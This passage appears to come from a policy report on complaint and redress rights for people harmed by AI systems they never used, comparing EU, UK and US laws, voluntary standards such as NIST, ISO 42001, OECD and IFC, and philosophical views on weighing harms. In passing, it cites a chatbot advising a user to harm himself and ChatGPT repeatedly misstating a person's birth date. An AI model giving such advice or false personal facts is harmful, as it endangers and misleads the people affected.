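California's rules offer a stronger remedy to fewer people. They apply to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Unlike Colorado's, they do not cover insurance or public benefits. They also apply only when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if an employee understands the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

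Before using the software on people the rules do cover, the company must tell them how it works, what the employee's role is and what happens if they opt out. It must also either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions, such as for certain hiring and admissions tools. People can also ask how the software used their information and what output it produced, and the company normally has 45 days to answer.

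A landlord who reads a tenant's score and then decides for himself could be subject to Colorado's rules but not California's. An older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful than either to the tenant whose report wrongly lists an eviction. If a landlord rejects her because of a screening report, he must tell her which company supplied it. That company must investigate her dispute free of charge, normally within 30 days, but the flat may go to someone else before then.

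### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI, which state laws do not govern. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services.

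Under the memorandum, people affected by these decisions should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies should also seek feedback from the public, which could include people who are not the subject of any decision. But the memorandum sets no deadline for a response, and agencies can waive its requirements in some circumstances. Because it is an instruction from one part of government to another, a person who never got a review would normally have to rely on some other law to sue the agency.

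### People depicted in intimate images

If someone puts a teacher's face into a fabricated sexual image, the law gives her a faster answer than it gives most rejected applicants. She has this protection even though nobody has made a decision about her, and she may never have used the software that made the image or the website that hosts it.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fabricated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host user content to run a removal process. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that she did not consent to it. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It must also explain the process in a clear and prominent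 notice. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

The short deadline gives platforms little time to check a request, and the Act protects them from liability if they remove something in good faith. It offers the person who posted the image no appeal. Someone could therefore use a false request to take down lawful material, and the person who posted it would also be an outsider with a reasonable claim to a hearing. A short deadline makes sense for intimate images because they spread quickly and viewers cannot forget what they have seen, but it would be a poor model for disputes that take time to investigate.

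The Take It Down Act covers platforms but not image generators. The EU's AI Act does cover generators. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to general-purpose image tools if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer (the "provider" in the Act) lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

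The explanatory part of the European Union's Digital Omnibus lists "notice and action mechanisms" among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training models to refuse. It does not require a complaints form, but a developer would struggle to show that it corrects reported misuse if the people in the images had no way to report it. The text also allows for differences in how developers release their systems, for instance as open-source models.

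The EU ban gives the teacher no removal deadline and no personal right against the developer, although it leaves her rights under national law intact. To get the image removed, she would turn to the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers websites and apps that host other people's content.

### Rights that do not depend on a decision

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives unusually broad standing. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, whether or not they have an account. The sender must identify where the content is and explain why it is illegal. The service must acknowledge the notice, decide on it "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender the result and how to challenge it.

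If an online platform rejects the notice, the sender has at least six months to complain under Article 20, free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint using software alone. Under Article 21, the sender can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. This body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, but its decision does not bind the platform. Non-users can use both procedures because the Act expressly includes people who have submitted notices. Small platforms are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from Article 16.

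This is one of the most complete feedback mechanisms these laws require for outsiders, with a channel, an answer and two further stages. But it covers only illegal content on a hosting service, so it doesn't help someone who objects to a credit score, a lawful but insulting chatbot answer or an email from an agent.

Article 85 of the AI Act is open to just as wide a range of complainants and covers a wider subject. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. This right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. The Act does not guarantee complainants a ruling on their case, so in practice Article 85 is closer to reporting than to contestation.

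Data protection law also gives people rights when no decision has been made about them. Under the GDPR, anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, including a passer-by filmed by a camera, can ask for a copy and have errors corrected. In the UK, organisations have also had to accept complaints about their handling of personal data since 19 June 2026. They must make it easy to complain, for instance with an online form, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, look into it and report the outcome. The duty applies whether or not the organisation uses AI, and however it makes its decisions. The woman with another claimant's advance on her file could use it to complain to DWP about the false record.

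### Gaps in redress in the UK

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, spent over a year examining whether these UK protections are enough, taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, concludes that they leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Many do not know that AI affected them. The report's examples include systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

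The committee also objects to where the law places responsibility. UK law mostly applies once an organisation deploys a system, and large developers can pass liability on to deployers with fewer resources and less ability to spot the risks. This is a fair criticism of a regime that relies on deployers alone, and it strengthens the case for requiring developers to help deployers investigate.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator to act as the central point of contact for concerns. At least 13 regulators now have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A central contact point would help most when the affected person cannot tell who deployed a system. It could not replace the deployer's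 own feedback mechanism, because a regulator cannot look up a claimant's file and pay her advance the same afternoon.

The committee also wants organisations to disclose AI systems that significantly affect "individuals, groups and communities", which would help people who never receive a decision. It warns that having a person in the process does not by itself make human involvement meaningful, which is directly relevant to the test in the UK's new Articles 22A to 22D.

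These are recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that ministers had already promised AI legislation in July 2024, but no dedicated bill had appeared by October 2026.

The committee wants its proposed bill to fully implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join it must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Affected people must also be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest decisions and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, and it binds only those that ratify. Rijo reports that the UK has signed but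 not ratified it. Even after ratification, people would mostly depend on national laws for a procedure they could use.

### Bystanders, recipients and communities

These exceptions show that the subject of a decision is not always the best protected. In the United States, platforms have 48 hours to act on a depicted person's request, and in the EU she can appeal if a platform refuses to act. Lawmakers may have found her case easier because she can identify the harmful item and the website hosting it, and removing the item is an obvious remedy. The other three kinds of affected third party each lack at least one of these advantages.

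A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a driverless car can request the footage under the GDPR if the company can identify her in it. That does not entitle her to an explanation of why the car failed to stop. Vehicle safety rules may require the company to report the incident, but to a regulator rather than to her. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to inform people exposed to systems that infer their emotions or sort them into categories by their physical features. Article 50 does not give those people a way to challenge the system.

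Article 50 probably also covers the supplier who receives a mistaken order by email from an AI agent. It requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. But it does not require the agent to name its user or operator, or to give the supplier an address for complaints. For anything more, she has to rely on general law, such as contract law if she has already shipped the goods.

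The law gives communities ways to be heard but hardly any right to an answer. A residents' association can complain about a policing system under Article 85 of the AI Act. From December 2027, the police force's impact assessment would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected. Neither provision would let the association demand a response from the police. The Council of Europe's convention goes furthest on paper, because it contemplates challenges to the use of a system as well as to single decisions, but it leaves each country to decide how to provide for them.

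Except under the Digital Services Act, the only rights that bystanders, recipients and communities can use are to receive notice, access data or complain to an authority. An organisation that wants to give them an answer will usually have to do more than the law requires.

### The duties compared

| Rule | Applies from | Who has standing | Trigger | What the person gets | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
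| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Subject of the decision | Significant decision by software alone | Human intervention, a chance to comment and contest | One month, plus two if complex |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | 5 February 2026 | Subject of the decision | Significant decision by software alone | Notice, human intervention, a chance to comment and contest | No deadline in these articles |
| UK data protection complaints | 19 June 2026 | Anyone whose data the organisation handles | Suspected breach of data protection law | Inquiry and outcome | Acknowledgement in 30 days |
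| AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 | Subject of the decision | Use of an Annex III system | Notice | No deadline |
| AI Act, Article 27 | 2 December 2027 | No individual right | First use by certain deployers | Assessment covering complaint arrangements | Before first use |
| AI Act, Article 85 | 2 August 2026 | Any person or organisation | Suspected breach of the Act | Authority takes the complaint into account | No deadline |
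| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but effect uncertain until December 2027 | Subject of the decision | Harmful decision based on an Annex III system | Explanation | No deadline |
| AI Act, intimate-image ban | 2 December 2026 | No individual right | System intended for such images or lacking safeguards | Prevention, and correction of reported misuse | No deadline |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | February 2024 | Anyone | Suspected illegal content | Decision on the notice | Without undue delay |
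| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | February 2024 | Users and people who sent notices | Platform's decision on content | Internal complaint, then a non-binding outside decision | Outside decision in 90 days, or up to 180 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Subject of the decision | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Explanation, correction of facts, human review if commercially reasonable | Explanation in 30 days |
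| California's rules | 1 January 2027 | Subject of the decision | Significant decision without human involvement | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal | Access normally in 45 days |
| Take It Down Act | 19 May 2026 | Person depicted or her representative | Intimate image published without consent | Removal, including known copies | 48 hours |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | April 2026 | People affected by a federal agency's decision | High-impact AI | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | "Timely" |
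| Council of Europe convention | After ratification | People whose human rights AI affects | Violation or significant effect | Remedies and complaints under national law | Left to each country |

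## What voluntary standards ask for

Organisations that want to do more for outsiders than the law requires can draw on several voluntary standards. Most cover anyone an AI system affects, including the pedestrians, email recipients and neighbourhoods that the law tends to leave out. But regulators do not directly enforce these standards, and the standards differ a good deal in what an organisation has to do after a complaint.

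### Collecting feedback

The main American example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. The framework lists outcomes for organisations to aim at, and a companion playbook suggests ways to reach them. According to an appendix, affected people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system or application", so a pedestrian near a driverless car would count.

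Under the outcome labelled GOVERN 5.1, organisations should have policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. A company might meet this with feedback from its own staff, because a sales manager is also outside the team. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses similar words in its guidance for companies to refer to feedback from departments such as procurement and marketing. NIST's list of options for achieving GOVERN 5.1 includes "recourse mechanisms for faulty AI system outputs" and engagement with communities that may suffer harm. But it also includes bug bounties (payments to people who find software flaws) and research on user experience, and an organisation could choose only those.

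MEASURE 3.3 is stronger, calling for processes that let end users and "impacted communities" "report problems and appeal system outcomes". Organisations should use the results when they evaluate the system. An appeal implies that somebody will reconsider the outcome. If DWP followed MEASURE 3.3, it would count successful benefit appeals when judging its Advances model. But NIST does not specify who hears the appeal, whether they must give reasons or how long they may take. MANAGE 4.1, which covers monitoring after a system goes into use, has the same gaps. It calls for plans that include "appeal and override" but does not describe either.

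*Measure*, the evaluation chapter of NIST's playbook, suggests assessing how well feedback mechanisms gather and use input from diverse groups. It also suggests tracking how long staff take to respond to software faults and repair them, but it does not suggest a maximum time.

NIST expects riskier systems to get more resources for managing risk, but it lets an organisation's leaders decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a weakness when the risk falls on other people, as it does in tenant screening. In a comment on a draft of the framework, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that affected communities needed more than a "consultative" role in AI development (ACLU, 2022). In the published playbook, organisations still consult them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

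NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook, so some of this may change. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the security agencies NSA and CISA for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, recommends channels for receiving "information from affected third parties".

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. Unlike with NIST's framework, an outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. Control A.8.3 requires the organisation to "provide capabilities for interested parties to report adverse impacts". ISO defines interested parties broadly enough to include people who merely believe that a decision affects them, so the rejected tenant would qualify without proving that the software made a mistake.

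A company could satisfy the wording of A.8.3 by providing just an email address, because the control does not require a reply. The standard's guidance sets higher expectations for a separate process that lets people, mainly employees and contractors, raise concerns about an organisation's role in AI. For that process, it recommends qualified staff, powers to investigate, protection from reprisals and a timely response. An organisation that already runs such a process for its staff could probably extend it to outsiders fairly cheaply.

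A certificate does not prove that A.8.3 is in place, either. Organisations may exclude a control if they justify the decision in a document called the statement of applicability. A council buying screening software should ask to see that document as well as the certificate.

### Challenges and grievances

A reporting channel does little for someone who wants a refusal reversed. The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, deal with challenges more directly. Under them, developers and deployers should provide information that enables "those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". That clearly includes non-users, but the principle covers only the information. Like Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, it would help the tenant prepare a challenge but would not give her anyone to take it to.

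The OECD has since described what a useful explanation might contain, such as the main factors in a decision or why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes. It also accepts limits on explanation, because making a system easier to explain can reduce its accuracy and the cost may fall hardest on small companies.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, go further, although they were not written with AI in mind. Under Principle 29, companies should "establish or participate in effective operational-level grievance mechanisms" for individuals and communities they may harm. An operational-level mechanism lets people complain directly to the company without first going to a court or regulator.

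The official commentary on Principle 29 settles several points that NIST and ISO leave open. A complaint does not have to allege a human rights abuse, so a clinic whose appointment reminders go to junk folders could use the mechanism. Companies should try to deal with problems before the harm grows and use complaints to spot patterns. They must not use the mechanism to stop people from going to court, which partly answers the worry that private justice will replace public justice. Because a company may "participate in" a mechanism instead of building its own, a housing association with forty flats could share one with other landlords.

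Principle 29 sets no deadlines, though Principle 31, on what makes a mechanism effective, calls for an indicative time frame for each stage. Principle 29 also applies only to businesses, so a claimant refused an advance by DWP would have to rely on the separate duties that the UN principles place on governments.

### Repairing the harm

In February 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, the most detailed of these texts on what a company owes people it has harmed. It is for multinational companies that supply data, money or computing power for AI, that develop or run AI systems, or that use them in any industry. Due diligence here means continually looking for harm the company may be involved in and dealing with it. The guidance counts everyone affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder. It says companies should make special efforts to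 engage with the most vulnerable, and that people can act through legitimate representatives, so a residents' association could act for its members.

The OECD's guidance has six steps. Step 3, on preventing and reducing harm, includes processes for reporting problems and appealing outcomes, in almost the same words as NIST's MEASURE 3.3. But these processes are only one of many practical examples, and the OECD acknowledges that not every example will suit every situation.

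Step 6, on remediation, is firmer. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to put people back where they would have been without it, and the remedy should be in proportion to the harm. The company should also provide, or cooperate with, a legitimate process through which people can complain and seek a response.

The OECD lists five forms of remedy, which a company can combine. For a tenant turned down because of somebody else's eviction, restitution might mean offering her the flat or the next similar one, and compensation could cover her hotel bills. What the OECD calls satisfaction might be an apology and an acknowledgement that the record was wrong. As a guarantee of non-repetition, the screening company could improve how it matches names or stop using the system. Rehabilitation (medical, psychological, legal or social support) would probably matter more to the teacher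 whose face someone put into a sexual image.

A company can provide these remedies directly, without a formal procedure, or cooperate with a court, an ombudsman or an industry scheme. This flexibility suits small deployers, but it lets a company point to a court that would take a year to help the tenant.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company owes under the guidance depends on its part in the harm.

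- A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy.
- A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, remedy its share, and use its influence over the other companies involved to reduce any remaining risk.
- A company that is only linked to harm, through a supplier or customer, should use its influence to get that business to act. It need not provide a remedy itself.

A contribution to harm has to be substantial. The OECD gives the example of a developer that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag negative remarks they make about their employer. One customer, which had reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss people who are organising a union. The developer contributes to this harm because the software's intended use was likely to hurt people, the software lacked safeguards, and the customer's record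 was a warning sign.

In a variation, the developer gives a university access to the same software for a productivity study, and the university also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, since neither the stated purpose nor the customer suggested a problem. The employees can still seek a remedy from the university, but their claim on the developer is much weaker than the union organisers'.

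This seems a fair way to divide blame, but it is hard for an outsider to apply. A rejected tenant cannot see what the developer knew about the screening company or what the contract between them says. The OECD says one company should not shift its responsibility to others, but it gives no procedure for working out who did what while the complainant waits. This is another reason for the deployer to answer to the complainant first and recover any costs from the developer afterwards.

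A company's connection to a harm can also change. The OECD describes a developer that trains a skin cancer detector on images labelled by another firm's workers, many of whom report that graphic material has harmed their mental health. At first, the developer is only linked to the harm. It may become a contributor if it keeps buying the firm's services and does nothing about it.

Reports from outsiders could have the same effect. A developer that has received fifty complaints about one customer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen another. This gives it a reason to act on complaints, but also a reason to avoid receiving them. The guidance limits the incentive to avoid complaints, because companies that follow it look for harm themselves, including by consulting the people affected.

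A company linked to harm may have considerable influence over the business causing it. The OECD suggests writing expectations into contracts and, if necessary, restricting updates, customer support or access to servers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could therefore pressure a screening company that ignores complaints.

### The gap in other frameworks

The OECD says that stakeholder engagement and remediation are "less comprehensively addressed in existing frameworks". Its guidance lists related provisions in other laws and standards for each step, and these lists support the claim. NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act appear for each of the first five steps, but not for Step 6. The list for Step 6 has the UN Guiding Principles and six others, including the EU's Digital Services Act.

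The tables may slightly understate what the other standards offer. MEASURE 3.3 covers appeals, and an appeal can lead to a remedy. ISO's control on external reporting does not appear in any of the six tables, although several neighbouring controls do. Still, neither standard contains an instruction to compensate the tenant or find her another flat.

AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from the Australian office that promotes the OECD's rules for multinationals, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that spent two years pressing for stronger text, was disappointed. It considers the guidance useful, particularly for its emphasis on engaging with affected people at every step, but objects that the text does not set out the range of harms AI can cause. The OECD left out such a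 list so that the guidance would not become outdated.

OECD Watch also complains that the guidance only implies that other standards are weak on engagement and remedy, when it should say so outright. The criticism is reasonable, because the OECD tells companies that following other frameworks will meet many of its expectations, and a compliance officer who already uses NIST's framework could easily miss that it largely omits remedy. The network's third objection is that the guidance does not directly address governments' use, and possible misuse, of AI. The most detailed text on remedies therefore offers little help to people affected by a public body's system, such as DWP's claimants.

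The guidance is voluntary, but unlike NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, it is linked to a complaints process. It builds on the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, and governments that support those guidelines run offices called National Contact Points. Any person or organisation can bring a case to these offices about a company's conduct anywhere in the world. The office offers mediation and must publish a final statement, which can include recommendations. It cannot order a company to pay, so the process is most useful against companies that care about their reputation.

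### Contacts for copyright owners and other outsiders

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a complaints procedure for one group of outsiders, rightsholders, who are people and companies that own copyright or related rights. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Those that sign its copyright chapter must name a contact for affected rightsholders and accept electronic complaints that they have broken the chapter's commitments.

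Signatories promise to act on these complaints "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. A novelist who has never used a chatbot could therefore complain that a developer's web crawler, a program that collects pages from the internet, had ignored instructions to stay off her site. But the code sets no deadline in days and does not guarantee her compensation. The procedure also does not cover a man about whom a chatbot has invented a criminal record. The code may include a procedure for copyright owners but not for him because they are well organised and able to sue.

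Some leading developers did not accept even this much. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

Developers have also set up some contact routes of their own, often where data protection law already gives non-users a claim. In 2023 Meta introduced a form for requests about personal information that it gets from third parties and uses to train generative AI. The same year OpenAI introduced a form for requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI asked for the prompts that had produced the data, so someone who had never used ChatGPT had to try it or find somebody who had.

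Anthropic has published an email address for website owners who think its crawler is malfunctioning. It asks them to write from an email account at the affected site, which helps it check that the report is genuine. This simple arrangement makes sense for a crawler, but a shop owner who receives a strange order from a customer's AI agent may not know which company to contact.

A contact route also doesn't guarantee a correction. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person.

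These routes are for people whose data, work or websites a developer has used. The tenant's problem is a decision another company made using the developer's model. If she contacts the developer, it will probably refer her to the screening company. That is fair only if she can identify the company and get an answer from it.

### The standards compared

| Text | Which non-users it covers | What they can expect | Time limit | How effort scales |
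|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Affected communities | A way to report problems and appeal | None | More resources for riskier systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.3 | Anyone affected, or who believes they are | A way to report harm | None | Left to the organisation's risk assessment |
| OECD AI Principles | People adversely affected | Information for a challenge | None | Information should suit the context |
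| UN Guiding Principle 29 | People and communities a business may harm | A grievance process that can provide a remedy | None, but Principle 31 calls for indicative time frames | With the company's size and the severity of harm, under Principle 14 |
| OECD Due Diligence Guidance, Step 6 | Anyone harmed, or their representatives | A complaint process and a remedy, if the company caused or contributed to the harm | None | With the harm, and with the company's size, resources and involvement |
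| EU code of practice, copyright chapter | Copyright owners only | Action on complaints | "Reasonable time" | Some allowance for smaller developers |

All six cover at least some people who do not use the system. The UN principle, Step 6 and the EU code clearly require more than an inbox, and NIST's reference to appeals implies the same. Unlike some newer laws, none sets a limit in days. An organisation that adopts one of these standards therefore has to set its own deadlines, and should base them on how soon the harm becomes hard to undo.

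The OECD gives the fullest account of how much effort a company should make. It ties effort to the severity of the harm but also allows for the company's size and resources. That allowance is reasonable for the form a mechanism takes but harder to justify for the result, because an applicant refused a home over someone else's eviction record suffers the same harm whether the landlord is large or small.

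## Weighing how many are affected, how badly, and how vulnerable they are

Development finance has a rule that companies must match their effort to the stakes, regardless of company size. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, including ones whose projects can harm people living nearby. Companies it funds must follow its Performance Standards, the first of which requires two separate ways to hear from outsiders (IFC, 2012).

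### A channel for everyone, a mechanism for those at risk

Paragraph 34 of Performance Standard 1 requires a company to have a procedure for receiving and registering messages from the general public, assessing the issues raised, tracking any responses, and adjusting how it manages the project. IFC's *Guidance Note 1* (2012) extends this to every project, including those unlikely to harm anyone, but allows a one-page procedure for simple cases. The company decides which messages are relevant and whether they need a response.

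Paragraph 35 requires a company whose project directly affects local communities to set up a grievance mechanism "scaled to the risks and adverse impacts" of the project. The mechanism is mainly for those communities. It must be free and easy to reach, protect complainants from retaliation, and still allow them to go to court. Under the guidance, large and complex projects should have the mechanism in place from the start of the impact assessment. Qualified staff who do not manage the business activities should handle complaints, and some projects may need an independent third party.

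IFC lets a company's overall management system vary with the company's size, but it scales the grievance mechanism only to the project's risks and impacts. By the same reasoning, a ten-person firm whose software determines who gets a flat could not use its small size to justify a weak mechanism.

The two-part structure suits AI systems. A mail provider could give the public a simple address for comments and reserve a proper review for senders such as the clinic whose appointment reminders disappear. But most AI deployers have no lender to require either. Two of IFC's assumptions also do not hold for AI systems.

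A dam developer can find the affected people on a map, because they live in the valley below, and can tell them about the grievance mechanism at a public meeting. The applicants whom a tenant-screening company scores live all over the country and may not know the company exists, so they need to hear about the mechanism when they hear about the decision.

IFC also assumes that the company already knows who belongs in which group. With a new AI system, the company may first learn that it has harmed someone it didn't expect to affect from a message to its public contact address. If the message describes serious harm, the company should move it to the grievance mechanism, whoever sent it.

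### Gravity, reach and irreversibility

To match a feedback mechanism to the risks, an organisation needs to judge how severe they are. Under Principle 14 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company is responsible for respecting human rights, but how it does so may vary with its circumstances and the severity of its impacts. According to the official commentary, severity is judged by the impacts' "scale, scope and irremediable character". These terms can mislead people who work in technology, because "scale" here means how grave the harm is, while "scope" covers how many people are affected.

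The OECD uses the same three factors in its 2026 guidance and gives AI examples of each. Its examples for gravity include a system that helps determine the length of criminal sentences. An extra year in prison is a grave harm even if the court uses the system on only a few defendants. Each defendant should therefore get a full review by someone who can change the sentence.

Its example of reach is a government welfare system whose biased recommendations lead officials to cancel payments to thousands of families. Losing the money is serious even for one family. The number of families also matters because the same bias probably contributed to many of the cancellations, so a successful complaint from one family is a reason to reopen the other cases.

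As an example of irreversible harm, the OECD describes a chatbot that advises a user to harm himself or other people. A ruling in the victim's favour would come too late. A warning beforehand could help, for instance from a relative who has seen the conversation, but only if staff watch the channel closely and have the authority to act the same day. Other harms become irreversible while the organisation considers the complaint. It can easily restore a cancelled payment in the first week, but restoring it three months later will not return an evicted family to its home.

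A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, as the UN's 2012 interpretive guide to the principles confirms. An organisation should therefore not let a low score for how many people are affected cancel out a high score for how badly they are affected.

### Keeping likelihood separate

The OECD treats the significance of a risk as depending on both severity and likelihood, but its table gives likelihood its own column. Evidence of likelihood might be numerous reports of people misusing similar systems, or a finding that 20% of a chatbot's users have seen it share violent content.

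Multiplying likelihood by severity could give a one-in-ten-thousand chance of wrongful imprisonment the same score as a frequent but minor delay, although the two call for quite different preparations. The likelihood estimate is also often the least reliable number in the calculation, particularly for a new system that nobody has yet been able to complain about. The OECD expects a company that faces both a rare, very severe risk and a common, milder one to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever is more significant at the time.

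An organisation should consider how likely a harm is when preparing for complaints, but likelihood should count for little when it decides how seriously to take a complaint about harm already done. If police wrongly arrest a man because of a face-matching error, the harm to him is just as serious even if such errors are rare.

### Why reach raises the duty

The number of people misjudged grows with the number scored, even if the error rate stays the same. If 1% of scores are wrong, a landlord who screens 500 applicants will misjudge about five, and a company that screens 500,000 will misjudge about 5,000.

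Rare disasters also become predictable when a system affects many people. Suppose one score in 100,000 has catastrophic consequences, such as leaving a family homeless. The landlord has roughly a 0.5% chance of causing such a case among his 500 applicants, so he could reasonably be surprised by one. The company should expect five and has less than a 1% chance of causing none, so it needs a procedure for these cases before the first one occurs.

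None of this shows that a harm to many people always deserves more effort than a harm to a few. That depends on whether small harms to different people can together outweigh a large harm to one person, which moral philosophers have argued about for decades.

### Can small harms outweigh a grave one?

Two hypothetical faults come to light on the same day. A mail filter has held up messages, so three million people have each lost two minutes, and a face-matching system has led police to detain 20 innocent people for 30 days each.

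| | Mail filter | Face-matching system |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 3,000,000 | 20 |
| Loss for each person | 2 minutes | 30 days in custody |
| Total time lost | 100,000 hours | 14,400 hours |

By total time lost, the mail filter is about seven times worse than the detentions, which is hard to believe. A defender of adding harms together would answer that an hour in a cell is much worse than an hour of waiting for email. If it is ten times worse, the detentions do more harm in total. But at that weight, a filter that reached 300 million people would do more harm than the detentions, and the same would be true of any fixed weight if enough people used email.

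The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because a decision has to be justifiable to each person separately, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. On this view, the 20 detainees come first regardless of the number of email users.

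Strictly comparing people one at a time also gives strange results, though. Suppose the second fault had instead led police to detain 400 people for 25 days each. The worst-off individuals are still the 20 who spent 30 days in custody, but few people would deal with them first if that meant leaving the 400 in their cells. Alastair Norcross raises a different difficulty in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Societies accept higher speed limits for a small convenience to each of many drivers, knowing that more people will die. One reply is that the drivers share both the benefit and the risk, whereas the detainees got nothing from the face-matching system.

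In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a middle position, that smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant beside it. Twenty-five days in custody is relevant beside 30 days, but two minutes without an email is not. Any cut-off between them will look somewhat arbitrary, because 30 days seems comparable with 15, 15 with eight, and so on down to a few minutes.

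This position is the most useful of the three for an organisation that handles complaints, even though the line it draws is blurred. No number of trivial complaints should delay the review of a grave one, but among complaints of similar gravity, the number of people affected should count. Organisations also have to choose between the many and the few less often than philosophical examples suggest. An engineer can repair the mail filter for all three million people while a caseworker looks into the detentions, so the organisation has to choose only if both faults need the same staff.

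An organisation should also check whether a harm that is small on average is serious for some people. Some of the three million delayed messages will be about hospital appointments and court dates. If one recipient in 100,000 missed something that important, the filter seriously harmed 30 people, and their complaints should be near the front of the queue even though the average delay was two minutes.

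### Small errors that accumulate

Minor errors can add up across many people without anyone noticing. If a camera system misreads number plates and wrongly charges a million drivers £2 each, it takes £2 million in total, but hardly anyone will take the time to dispute £2. The operator may get a few dozen complaints and conclude that the system works well. Because the number of complaints will never be in proportion to the money lost when individual losses are this small, a few well-founded reports should be enough to make the operator search its records and refund everyone affected.

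Errors can also accumulate on one person. When landlords judge applicants separately, they make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one wrongly rejects can try another. If twenty landlords buy the same score, the same error may leave her with nowhere to live, even though each landlord has refused her only once. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that arbitrary decisions become a serious moral problem when the same algorithm shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

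IFC deals with a physical version of this problem. A company must consider cumulative impacts, which are the effects its project adds to those of other existing or planned developments, as when several factories draw water from one river. The requirement covers only impacts that scientists or the affected communities have raised as important, so complaints are one way a cumulative impact gets attention. In tenant screening, the company that sells the score is best placed to notice the cumulative harm, because it may have a record of all twenty applications while each landlord knows about only one. It should therefore judge how serious a wrong score is by its effect on her whole search for a home.

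### Three kinds of vulnerability

The same error does not harm everyone equally. Paragraph 12 of IFC's Performance Standard 1 requires companies to identify people whom a project may affect differently or disproportionately because they are disadvantaged or vulnerable. The accompanying list of factors, which includes ethnicity, age, literacy, sickness, disability and poverty, is a useful prompt, but it mixes three conditions that call for different responses.

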